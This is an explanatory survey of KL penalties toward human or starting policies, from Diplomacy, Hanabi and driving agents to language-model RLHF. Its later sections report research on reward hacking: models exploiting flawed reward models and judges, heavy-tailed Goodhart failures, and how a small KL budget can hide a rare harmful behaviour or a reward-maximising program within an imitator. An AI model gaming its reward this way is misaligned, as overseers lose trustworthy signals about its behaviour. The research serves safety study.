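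It also makes the training budget of DeepMind's ablation look more important. The agent without human data trained for 10 billion steps. The second Generals.io agent trained for 26 times as many in an easier game, and it began with artificially short distances to its target, which DeepMind's agent did not. A fairer test in StarCraft II would give the agent far more training and a similar series of easier games, perhaps with the bases close together or some buildings already in place. Pluto comes closest to such a test because Brood War has the same kinds of units, buildings and research, but it cannot settle the question because it has no rating.

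The later work suggests that human data matters more when agents have less experience to learn from. TStarBot-X generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate, and its developers needed more help from human replays and rules. A fast simulator can replace some of this help, but StarCraft II runs far more slowly than a grid game that fits entirely on a GPU.

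## 2021 to 2026: Staying close to human play when others must coordinate with the agent

A fast simulator could replace human games in Generals.io because the agent only had to win. An agent that has to cooperate with people needs more than simulated games with copies of itself, because it can't learn from those games which of several workable habits people have adopted.

### Why self-play can learn the wrong convention

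A StarCraft II match is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games have a minimax strategy, which gives the best result a player can guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, that means playing each option at random a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. StarCraft is far too large for anyone to compute its minimax strategy, and AlphaStar did not have it, since people beat it with cannon rushes. But a player who had it would win at least half of evenly matched games without knowing anything about people, so in principle AlphaStar's human data was a shortcut to a goal that does not depend on humans.

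Driving is different because agents trained by self-play have no reason to prefer one side of the road to the other, as Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) point out in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. Suppose two drivers meet, and each gets +1 if both keep left or both keep right, and −1 if they crash. An agent that trains with copies of itself may learn either rule, and it earns the maximum of +1 in training either way. If it learned to keep left, it earns −1 with every driver who keeps right. Longer training would not help, because the agent already plays perfectly with its copies. With ten independent conventions of this kind, only one training run in 1,024 would match people on all of them.

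Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) give language as the clearest example in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Agents that learned to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not end up using English, even with unlimited computing power.

A KL penalty can settle such a choice with little loss of reward, because both conventions earn the same reward and only one is close to human behaviour. But it has to act early in training. Suppose people keep right 99% of the time, the penalty has weight b, and the learning policy comes first in the KL divergence. An agent that always keeps left has a penalty of b ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6b, while one that always keeps right has a penalty of about 0.01b. At the start of training, when agents choose sides at random, left and right earn the same average reward, so even a tiny penalty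 moves them toward keeping right. Once all of them keep left, an agent that switches alone sees its reward drop from +1 to −1, and the penalty outweighs this loss only if b is above about 0.44.

### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game set on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 of them wins. Each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. Units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province normally needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. According to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), the rules prevent anyone from winning without help from others. In the "no-press" version, which AI researchers have studied for years, players cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

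If a game ends without a winner, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all the players' squares. Players with 16, 10 and 8 centres would score 61%, 24% and 15%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, with no human games and no extra rewards. A player often has more than 10^20 possible actions on a turn, because the orders for different units combine. One network therefore proposed a small set of actions, another estimated the value of the positions they led to, and a search computed an approximate equilibrium among them. The program also changed the orders of a few neighbouring units in promising actions to find good ones that the first network had not proposed.

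DORA reached a superhuman level without human data in a two-player version, France against Austria. It averaged 78% over 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand, after a statistical correction for luck. It was still far from a minimax strategy, since an agent trained specifically to exploit it won at least 86% of games.

In the full game, Bakhtin and colleagues had one agent play with six copies of another. DipNet, from *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019), learned to imitate more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot adds a one-turn search to networks trained on human games.

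| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

Weakness at the full game probably doesn't explain DORA's 11.0%, because SearchBot should then have done better among six DORAs. Stronger evidence comes from the two DORA runs, which used the same method with different random numbers. Each scored well below 14.3% among copies of the other, so a difference in strength cannot explain both results. More likely, each run settled on its own conventions. A support order works only if it matches the attack exactly, so two agents that would each do well with copies of themselves can fail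 as allies.

DORA scored above average when playing with DipNet, a human-like agent, but SearchBot scored 49.4% in the same position. The agent that started from human play did much better than DORA with human-like opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues got this result by keeping the network that proposed its actions frozen during training games and stopping training early.

### Search with a KL penalty

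Freezing the proposals limits which actions an agent considers, but not which of them it prefers. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, put the human policy into the objective of the search itself. Their method, piKL, makes each player maximise

$$u(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

where u is the player's expected reward, τ is a policy trained to imitate people, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The program solves this problem afresh on every turn of a game, whereas AlphaStar's penalty applied only during training.

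In Diplomacy, the program samples up to 30 likely actions for each player from the imitation policy, then simulates many rounds in which the players choose among them. After each round, it calculates how well each action would have done against the other players' choices and shifts probability toward the better ones, while the penalty pulls each player's probabilities back toward those of the imitation policy. Because the search covers all seven players, it produces both a plan for the agent and a prediction of what the others will do.

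Jacob and colleagues needed no new algorithm for chess and Go, because Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo Zero used, already approximately solves a problem of this form, with the human policy as the first argument of the KL divergence. They combined the search with networks trained on human games, varied how closely it followed those networks, and measured how often the program's preferred move matched the one a person had played.

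| Players predicted | Imitation alone | Search, best setting | Search, weakest pull toward human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1,100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1,500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1,900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Most of the gains are small, but the standard error is only about 0.1 points. Search also won more than 85% of games against imitation alone, so up to a point it made the policy both stronger and more human. This is probably because people plan ahead, and a network that imitates single moves captures that planning poorly. Stronger players presumably plan more deeply, and the gain in chess was largest for the strongest group. When the pull toward human play was too weak, search chose moves that people would not play.

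In Diplomacy, search with a penalty weight (λ) of 0.1 predicted human orders as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitation agents. With a λ of 0.001, search scored about 5% higher than it did without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better. DORA's preferred orders matched human ones only 29.1% of the time, and the self-play agent that started from human play matched them only 37.8% of the time.

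Jacob and colleagues put the two policies in opposite orders in the KL penalties for their chess search and piKL, but they did not find the exact form of the penalty critical. This does not show how much the order mattered for AlphaStar, because a search starts again from the human policy on every turn, while a policy in training can lose a strategy that it stops using.

### Diplodocus and its range of penalties

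Some people plan more carefully than others, and a single λ doesn't account for that difference. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced it with a set of values in their 2022 agent, Diplodocus. During a game, the search repeatedly draws each player's λ at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

Suppose people give the usual order 90% of the time and an alternative 10% of the time, and the alternative raises the expected score from 30% to 32%. By the formula for the penalised optimum, a player with a λ of 0.1 chooses the alternative 12% of the time, one with a λ of 0.01 chooses it 45% of the time, and the other two choose it almost always. The average is 64%, so the agent plans for opponents who may find the alternative or follow habit. The agent uses a λ of 0.0001 for its own move, so it nearly always chooses the alternative. It uses larger values on the first turn, which makes its openings more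 varied and more human.

Diplodocus also used this kind of search during self-play, always with the same imitation policy as the reference. Its value network therefore learned to predict how positions turn out when everyone plays competently and in a fairly human way. BRBot, a comparison agent, instead learned the best response to plain imitation agents. Those agents blunder more than people do, so a plan that relies on their blunders may fail against real players.

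In the test with people, 62 participants ranging from beginners to experts played 200 games. Each game had six humans and one program, and the humans did not know which player was the program. Each program played 50 games.

| Agent | Average score | Elo rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High, trained with λ of 0.01 and 0.1 | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low, trained with λ of 0.0001 and 0.1 | 26% | 3 |
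| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The averages have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the tournament does not establish whether Diplodocus is stronger than BRBot or the best people, one of whom averaged 25%. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three standard errors. DORA's method had produced superhuman play in the two-player version, but DORA was about average in games with six humans. Three experts also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

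During training, Diplodocus-High's score rose while it remained good at predicting human moves. An agent that only started from human networks drifted away from human play, as DORA did. In AlphaStar's ablation, reinforcement learning that started from human parameters but had no penalty had likewise brought little benefit.

### Exploration and compatibility as different purposes

Both Diplomacy teams contrast their penalties with AlphaStar's. AlphaStar's penalty was mainly for exploration and variety, whereas Jacob and colleagues wanted to model human play. These purposes overlap, since AlphaStar also had to play well against people, but the difference affects whether something else could replace the human data. A better exploration method could in principle replace it in StarCraft, where the aim is to beat any opponent. In Diplomacy or traffic, an agent that explored perfectly could still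 settle on a convention nobody else uses.

AlphaStar's KL penalty applied to the agent's own choices, while Diplodocus applies its stronger penalties to its model of the players and a very weak one to its own final move. Diplodocus can therefore predict human habits without adopting all of them.

### Driving with half an hour of human data

Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained an imitation policy on about 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They then used self-play to train agents to reach a destination, with a small KL penalty for diverging from that policy. On the training scenes, the penalty brought the agents' paths 60% closer to human ones, while the share of agents that reached their destination fell by about one percentage point.

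In 10,000 new scenes, the penalty reduced the collision rate from 8.9% to 6.4% when every car used the same policy, and from 27.3% to 14.7% when the other cars replayed recorded human trips. Agents trained without the penalty had learned to drive much better with copies of themselves than with people, as the argument about conventions predicts.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a faster simulator and the equivalent of 63 years of self-play. It compared the resulting agents with an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving.

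| Measure | Self-play | Self-play with penalty, 30 minutes of human data | Imitation, 52 days of human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trips when all cars use the same policy | 96.7% | 96.8% | 65.4% |
| At-fault collisions among replayed human drivers | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Trips that left the road among replayed drivers | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 | 0.755 |

The realism score compares speeds, distances and positions with those in human recordings. The penalty raised this score without lowering the success rate, but it made the agents slower, increasing the average trip from 38 steps to 64. Training discounted rewards by 1% per step, so arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.68 and arriving after 64 is worth 0.53. The more human driving therefore scored about 23% lower on the reward that self-play maximised. It is debatable whether slower driving is a real drawback,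 since few people try to arrive as fast as physically possible, but the agents also left the road more often, which is clearly a drawback.

More human data made little difference. With 30 hours instead of 30 minutes, the at-fault collision rate was 0.8%. With only ten minutes, agents had more collisions of all kinds among replayed drivers than agents without a penalty (3.9% against 2.7%), probably because the imitation policy was poor. These results are consistent with human data mainly selecting among driving styles that self-play can already learn.

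Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, used a much larger imitation model as the reference and raised realism from 0.710 to 0.741. The best imitation model reached 0.766, but it collided and left the road more often. They also tested which part of the human signal mattered. With the learning policy first, the penalty has two parts:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\tau(a)+H(\pi)$$

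The KL penalty has two parts. The first rewards actions that people often take, and the second is the entropy of the agent's policy. If 60% of drivers go straight at a junction and 40% turn, an agent that always goes straight gets the highest reward from the first part alone, but it must match the 60/40 split to minimize the full penalty. In an ablation, agents with only the task reward scored 0.70 for realism. Adding a reward for likely human actions gave 0.69, while adding the full KL penalty gave 0.73.

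Realism scores can be misleading. Chang and colleagues describe a case in which the recorded driver turned into a car park and their agent got a low score for continuing safely along the road. None of the three studies tested its agents with people on real roads, and a replayed driver cannot react to the agent.

### Human likeness and compatibility in cooperative games

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give a limited number of hints, whose meaning depends partly on convention. A perfect score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes scores zero.

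In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues trained agents to imitate about 148,000 games from an online community, then improved them by self-play with a KL penalty. The two-player agents gained 3 and 4 points and reached about 23, while their accuracy in predicting human moves fell by 3 and 8 percentage points. The three-player agents gained 14 and 16 points with a similar loss of accuracy. Much of their gain came from avoiding scores of zero, which they had received in at least 66% of their games before the self-play training.

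The researchers then used these agents as stand-ins for people to test other methods. They released only 1,858 two-player games for training, to see how well each method used a small amount of human data.

| Method | Human games used | Average score with the stand-ins | Error in predicting human moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to an imitation policy | 1,858 | 19.41 | 10.82 |
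| Self-play with a KL penalty | 1,858 | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Imitation | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0.86 |

The penalty improved on ordinary self-play by less than three points. Off-belief learning, which restricts the conventions that agents can develop, did far better without any human data. The imitation agent predicted people's moves best but was the worst partner, because it played so badly that at least half its games ended with zero points. Close resemblance to people therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent is useful to them, and an agent can cooperate well while choosing rather different moves.

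The penalty worked better in driving than in Hanabi even though there was less driving data. The Hanabi games contain about 120,000 turns, whereas 30 minutes of driving contain 18,000 decisions. Hanabi's conventions may be harder to learn from few examples, and one misread hint can ruin a game. A driver may need only a few general habits, such as keeping a distance and giving way.

Training with varied partners is another alternative to a human reference policy. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) applies it to Overcooked, a game in which players share a kitchen. Its agent, CECP, trained with a population of self-play agents that had developed distinct conventions, so it could not rely on any single convention. CECP outperformed earlier methods when its partners were agents trained to imitate people. The researchers also had 73 people play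 with CECP and five other agents, which tests compatibility more directly than using replayed drivers or Hanabi stand-ins.

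## 2019 to 2026: The same penalty in language models and its limits

Language models are trained in two stages much like AlphaStar's. They first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of mostly human text, as AlphaStar's supervised policy learned to predict a player's next action. Reinforcement learning then changes the model's behaviour, often with a KL penalty for moving away from its starting version. A game of StarCraft has a definite winner, but the quality of a summary or a piece of advice is a matter of judgement, so developers often use an imperfect measure of it as the reward. In that case, the penalty also has to keep the model from exploiting the measure's errors.

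### Training on human preferences in 2019

At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the language model GPT-2 to summarise articles and to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. People looked at four candidate texts at a time and picked the best. From these choices, the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that gives any text a score. They then used reinforcement learning to maximise

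$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

where x is the prompt, y is the response, r is the reward model's score, π is the learning policy, ρ is the starting model and β is the weight of the penalty. Averaged over the model's own responses, the last term is β KL(π‖ρ). The learning policy comes first here, whereas AlphaStar's penalty probably put the supervised policy first. The logarithm for a whole response is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so every token contributes to the penalty while the score comes only at the end, like the result of a game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still describes this as the typical form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

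Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep responses varied, as an entropy bonus would, and to keep the model near the kind of text that the reward model scores reliably. In the style tasks the penalty was also part of the goal, because people judged only the style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they trained a model without the penalty to score well on an automatic measure of positive sentiment, it wrote gibberish such as "easily easily easily".

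*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence that updates it. The optimal model under the penalty therefore produces a range of texts instead of only the highest-scoring one.

For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to reach a chosen total divergence, 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text. A nat is the unit of KL divergence computed with natural logarithms, as it is throughout. People preferred the resulting continuations, which were only 24 tokens long, to the starting model's in 86% and 88% of cases.

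The penalty can keep a model's English fluent without making its content acceptable. In one case, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, but the penalty still pulled the model toward natural language. The researchers had told people to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. Without a working penalty, it would probably have produced gibberish.

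The penalty also could not correct the human judgements on which the reward was based. In news summaries, the model copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time, and the judges still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 84% of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that the judges mainly looked for copying because it was a quick way to check accuracy.

### Quality rises, then falls

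Researchers need to know the true quality of a model's responses at every stage to measure how far it can safely optimise an imperfect reward. Asking people would have been too expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking both the proxy and gold scores.

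The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of KL(π‖ρ), the gold score during reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(A-B\ln d)$$

where A and B are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(A/B − 1), and the score is back to zero at d = e^(A/B), which is 2.7 times as far. Since KL is the square of d, a model that reaches 7.4 times the KL of its peak has lost everything it gained. Larger proxies had a smaller B, so their peaks came later and were higher.

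Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the model stopped moving away from the starting model sooner. At any given distance, the penalised models earned higher proxy scores than the unpenalised ones, with no measurable difference in gold score. The penalty therefore did no more for the gold score than stopping training early would have done. The researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Their algorithm also limits how much the policy changes between updates, so even the runs without a penalty were somewhat constrained.

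This differs from AlphaStar's ablation, where the penalty made the agent much stronger after the same amount of training. One likely reason is that a reward model stays fixed, while opponents in self-play keep changing. But DeepMind published only final ratings, so the StarCraft agent trained without the penalty may also have peaked early and then declined.

The fall in quality also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods.

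Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of quality among responses, K is the total KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot help. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the useful limit by only about 2.3 nats. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in quality.

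These limits do not apply directly to reinforcement learning, because Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from the starting model instead of training a new one. Gao and colleagues had compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, a similar selection method that generates n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats when n is 1,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL to reach the same improvement, so the same number of nats can represent very different amounts of optimisation.

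### Raising a one-in-a-million behaviour to one half

A limit on KL restricts the total change in a policy without restricting which behaviour changes. Suppose the starting model does something harmful in one episode out of a million, where an episode is a whole conversation or task. If training raises the probability of this behaviour from q to p and changes nothing else, the divergence over the episode is

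$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

For q = 0.000001 and p = 0.5, this comes to

$$0.5\ln(500{,}000)+0.5\ln(0.5)\approx 6.56-0.35=6.2$$

The divergence of an episode equals the expected sum of the divergences at its steps, so a divergence of about 6 over 1,000 steps averages about 0.006 per step. That is enough to shift a choice between two equally likely actions to about 56% and 44%, which hardly anyone would notice in a single decision.

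| New probability of the behaviour | KL over the episode | Average per step over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.00008 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 0.0011 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 0.0062 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 0.012 |
| 100% | 13.8 | 0.014 |

Ziegler and colleagues' limit of 10 nats over just 24 tokens would allow such a behaviour in about 76% of episodes. Picking the best of 1,000 ordinary responses produces nearly as much KL divergence as making the harmful behaviour happen half the time. The size of the divergence is therefore weak evidence of whether a change is harmless.

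Much smaller limits on the KL divergence do guarantee that probabilities change little. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses Pinsker's inequality, which states that no event's probability can change by more than the square root of half the KL divergence. A total divergence of 0.02 nats therefore keeps every change within 10 percentage points. At 6.2 nats, the bound is above 100 points, so it doesn't rule out any change.

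The behaviour also has to come up during training and score high enough to outweigh the penalty. At its original rate, a one-in-a-million behaviour would come up about twice in Ziegler and colleagues' two million training episodes. The policy that maximises the penalised reward would produce it half the time if it scored 13.8β more than all other responses, assuming those score the same as each other. For news summaries, β was 0.1 and the researchers had scaled the starting model's scores to a standard deviation of 1, so the behaviour would have to score 1.4 standard deviations higher. For summaries of Reddit posts, β was 0.03, so 0.4 standard deviations would be enough.

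### Reward models with extreme errors

Even a total KL close to zero may not prevent exploitation if a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, treats the learned reward as the sum of true quality and an error. The outcome depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

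Scores are heavy-tailed if, for example, the fraction of the starting model's texts scoring above t is 1/t³. A policy can then add at least 10 to its average score by raising the probability of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. If the fraction is e^(−t), the scores are light-tailed, and the same gain requires much more divergence from the starting model.

| Scores the policy seeks | How often it gets them | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
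|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Above 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

When the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can produce outputs with increasingly extreme scores at increasingly rare intervals, so its divergence from the starting model shrinks toward zero while its average score stays high. Its true quality is no better than the starting model's, because it behaves like that model almost all the time. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy reaches any chosen average score within any KL limit, however small.

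They also prove that if error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets the expected true quality grow without bound. Independence is a strong assumption. Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell, and Kwa and colleagues think this is because error and quality depend on each other. A text that exploits the reward model may also have lower true quality.

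Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores, but the best one was so improbable that a policy writing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is good evidence that these two models are not prone to the catastrophic failure, though a stronger search might find worse texts. They add that policies that occasionally write such texts are only one family that scores well, and training may not find them.

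A bounded reward rules out this failure. AlphaStar's reward for the result of a game never exceeded +1, and it was also correct. But bounding a reward can distort it in other tasks. A trading program with a bounded reward would receive the same reward for a very large loss as for a smaller loss that had already reached the bound.

### Staying close to an imperfect imitator

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines errors in the reference policy. Even if developers trust the people whose behaviour a model has learned, the penalty compares the agent with the model, which only approximates those people.

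An agent can have a small KL divergence from a model of a person but a large one from the person, even when the model closely matches the person. Suppose a careful person never deletes a colleague's files, but a model of that person gives deletion a probability of 1% because it has too little data to rule it out. The divergence from the person to the model is only about 0.01. An agent that behaves exactly like the model has no penalty, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes deletes files and the person never does.

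Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that uses every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each explanation, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs and then chooses actions that maximise the reward. Until that event occurs, both fit the data equally well, and the second program is only slightly longer. If it needs 20 extra bits, an unrealistically small number, the imitator gives it a weight of at least 2^(−20), about one in a million, relative to the first. An agent can follow the second program with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, however long it goes on acting.

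This limit does not depend on how safely the people behaved. More data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. The result is worrying only if the reward is flawed enough that nearly maximising it is harmful, and the agent is capable enough to discover how to do so. The idealised imitator cannot be run on a computer, so the researchers tested whether a real language model has a similar weakness.

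In one experiment, an agent wrote a teacher's side of a chat while the language model Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. The agent had a fixed limit on its KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole 256-token episode.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student soon fell silent too. Most of the divergence came at the start. Once the transcript contained a few empty turns, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. The AlphaStar penalty has a similar weakness, because the supervised policy also bases its predictions on the agent's earlier actions. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 judged Mixtral's ordinary transcripts better than the agent's in 89% of comparisons at 20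 nats and 85% at 10.

When the researchers made the chats longer without raising the total limit, the average divergence per token fell, but empty turns stayed about as common under a 10-nat limit and became more common under a 20-nat limit. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence. The experiment supports their claim that an agent can switch a model into a simple, unusual pattern, but silence is a poor guide to what a highly capable agent might do.

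The researchers propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the data assigns to it. It uses the remaining probability to ask a human for help. An agent that stays within a KL limit of this imitator will, with high probability, also stay within that limit of the trusted person. No one yet knows how to build a practical version, and the researchers accept that staying this close to people could limit an agent's abilities.

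### Reasoning models without the penalty

Developers can avoid a learned reward altogether on some tasks. For example, a program can check the final answer to a maths problem. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that reinforcement learning for language models had largely moved to rewards of this kind by 2026.

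*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes an influential system that has no KL penalty toward the starting model. (The name is unrelated to the DAPO penalty in TStarBot-X.) The system gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers left out the KL penalty because, they argue, a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Their model scored 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, against 47% for a comparable DeepSeek model that took twice as many training steps.

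This shows that training can work well without the penalty, but not that removing it helped. The researchers reported results for adding five other changes to a baseline one at a time, but not for removing the penalty. The system also kept other restraints. Training stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 28% since the responses were generated. The researchers raised this limit from 20% because the model's answers were becoming nearly identical, and the higher limit helped keep them varied.

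Other papers, including *UloRL* (2025), followed DAPO in dropping the penalty. This also saves computing power, because training no longer needs the reference model's probabilities. *GUI-Libra* kept the penalty for a task with less reliable rewards. Its agents earned reward for matching a recorded person's action, though a different action could be just as good. The penalty limited how far the agents moved into situations where this reward was a poor guide.

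Reinforcement learning may also keep a model fairly close to its starting point without a penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to supervised training on new tasks such as maths and tool use. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less of what they could do before. The KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task with the starting model first, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image task and 71% in language models.

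They attribute this to the model learning from its own answers. Suppose it solves a problem 25% of the time: 15% with algebra, 8% with a diagram and 2% by trial and error. The closest policy that always succeeds keeps these proportions, using the methods 60%, 32% and 8% of the time. Its divergence from the starting model is ln 4, or 1.4 nats. Supervised training on solutions that all use trial and error would give a divergence of ln 50, or 3.9 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions and with rewards of 0 or 1, reinforcement learning converges to the closest successful policy.

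The experiments used language models with 3 billion parameters and a robot model with 7 billion, and they do not show whether the pattern holds for the largest models. The theorem also assumes that the set of successful answers stays fixed, but in self-play that set changes.

### Whether the penalty preserves variety

Staying close to the starting model does not guarantee that several methods survive. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes from a theoretical model that, without a KL penalty, training concentrates on the valid strategies that were likeliest at the start. For example, if a model uses algebra 60% of the time, another method 32% and trial and error 8%, and all three earn full reward, algebra gets 7.5 times as large a push as trial and error, so its lead grows. As with driving conventions, even a very small penalty can in principle decide the outcome, here by preserving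 the original split, because all three methods earn the same reward.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise finds that variety keeps declining without a penalty. It also finds that the penalty preserves variety but somewhat lowers training accuracy, a tradeoff that is worthwhile only if the starting model is reasonably good. When the starting model is weak, the penalty mostly limits how much it improves. The kickstarting experiments with game-playing agents had shown a similar result with a weak teacher.

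In practice, the order of the two policies in the penalty seems to matter. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained without a penalty got worse on this measure, and so did models whose penalty put the learning policy first. Outside the subject they were trained on, the models with this penalty could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. With the starting model first, training improved both pass@k and the success rate of single attempts. This fits the calculation for ground and air units in StarCraft, where a weak penalty preserved the less successful strategy only when the human policy came first.

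*ARMOR* (2026) reports the same weakness in KL penalties that take the learning policy as their first argument, and finds that those strong enough to keep training stable also prevented improvement.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found the opposite ranking in its maths experiments, where putting the learning policy first worked better. It attributes this to the other order keeping more randomness than was useful. The two results are compatible if the aims differ. Variety helps when a model gets many attempts or has to keep learning, while a model that must give one correct answer may do better by settling on its most reliable method.

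A penalty may also help prevent training from collapsing, but the evidence is mixed. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing it made training collapse when the only reward came at the end, though that penalty pulled toward a recent version of the policy, not the starting model. Penalties toward the starting model with a weight of 0.001 failed to prevent collapse in both *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) and *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026). *Stable Asynchrony* also found that the penalty lowered the model's best accuracy. The other paper notes that a stronger penalty might have prevented the collapse while restricting learning.

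### Recent tests against reward exploitation

Experiments in 2026 largely agree with Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty is a weak defence against a flawed reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a model to score well with a second language model acting as judge, using penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, the trained model exploited the first judge to a similar degree at every weight. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that stronger penalties kept the model closer to its starting point but discouraged useful changes as well as harmful ones. A method that held back only the updates where the reward model was unreliable reached higher true quality.

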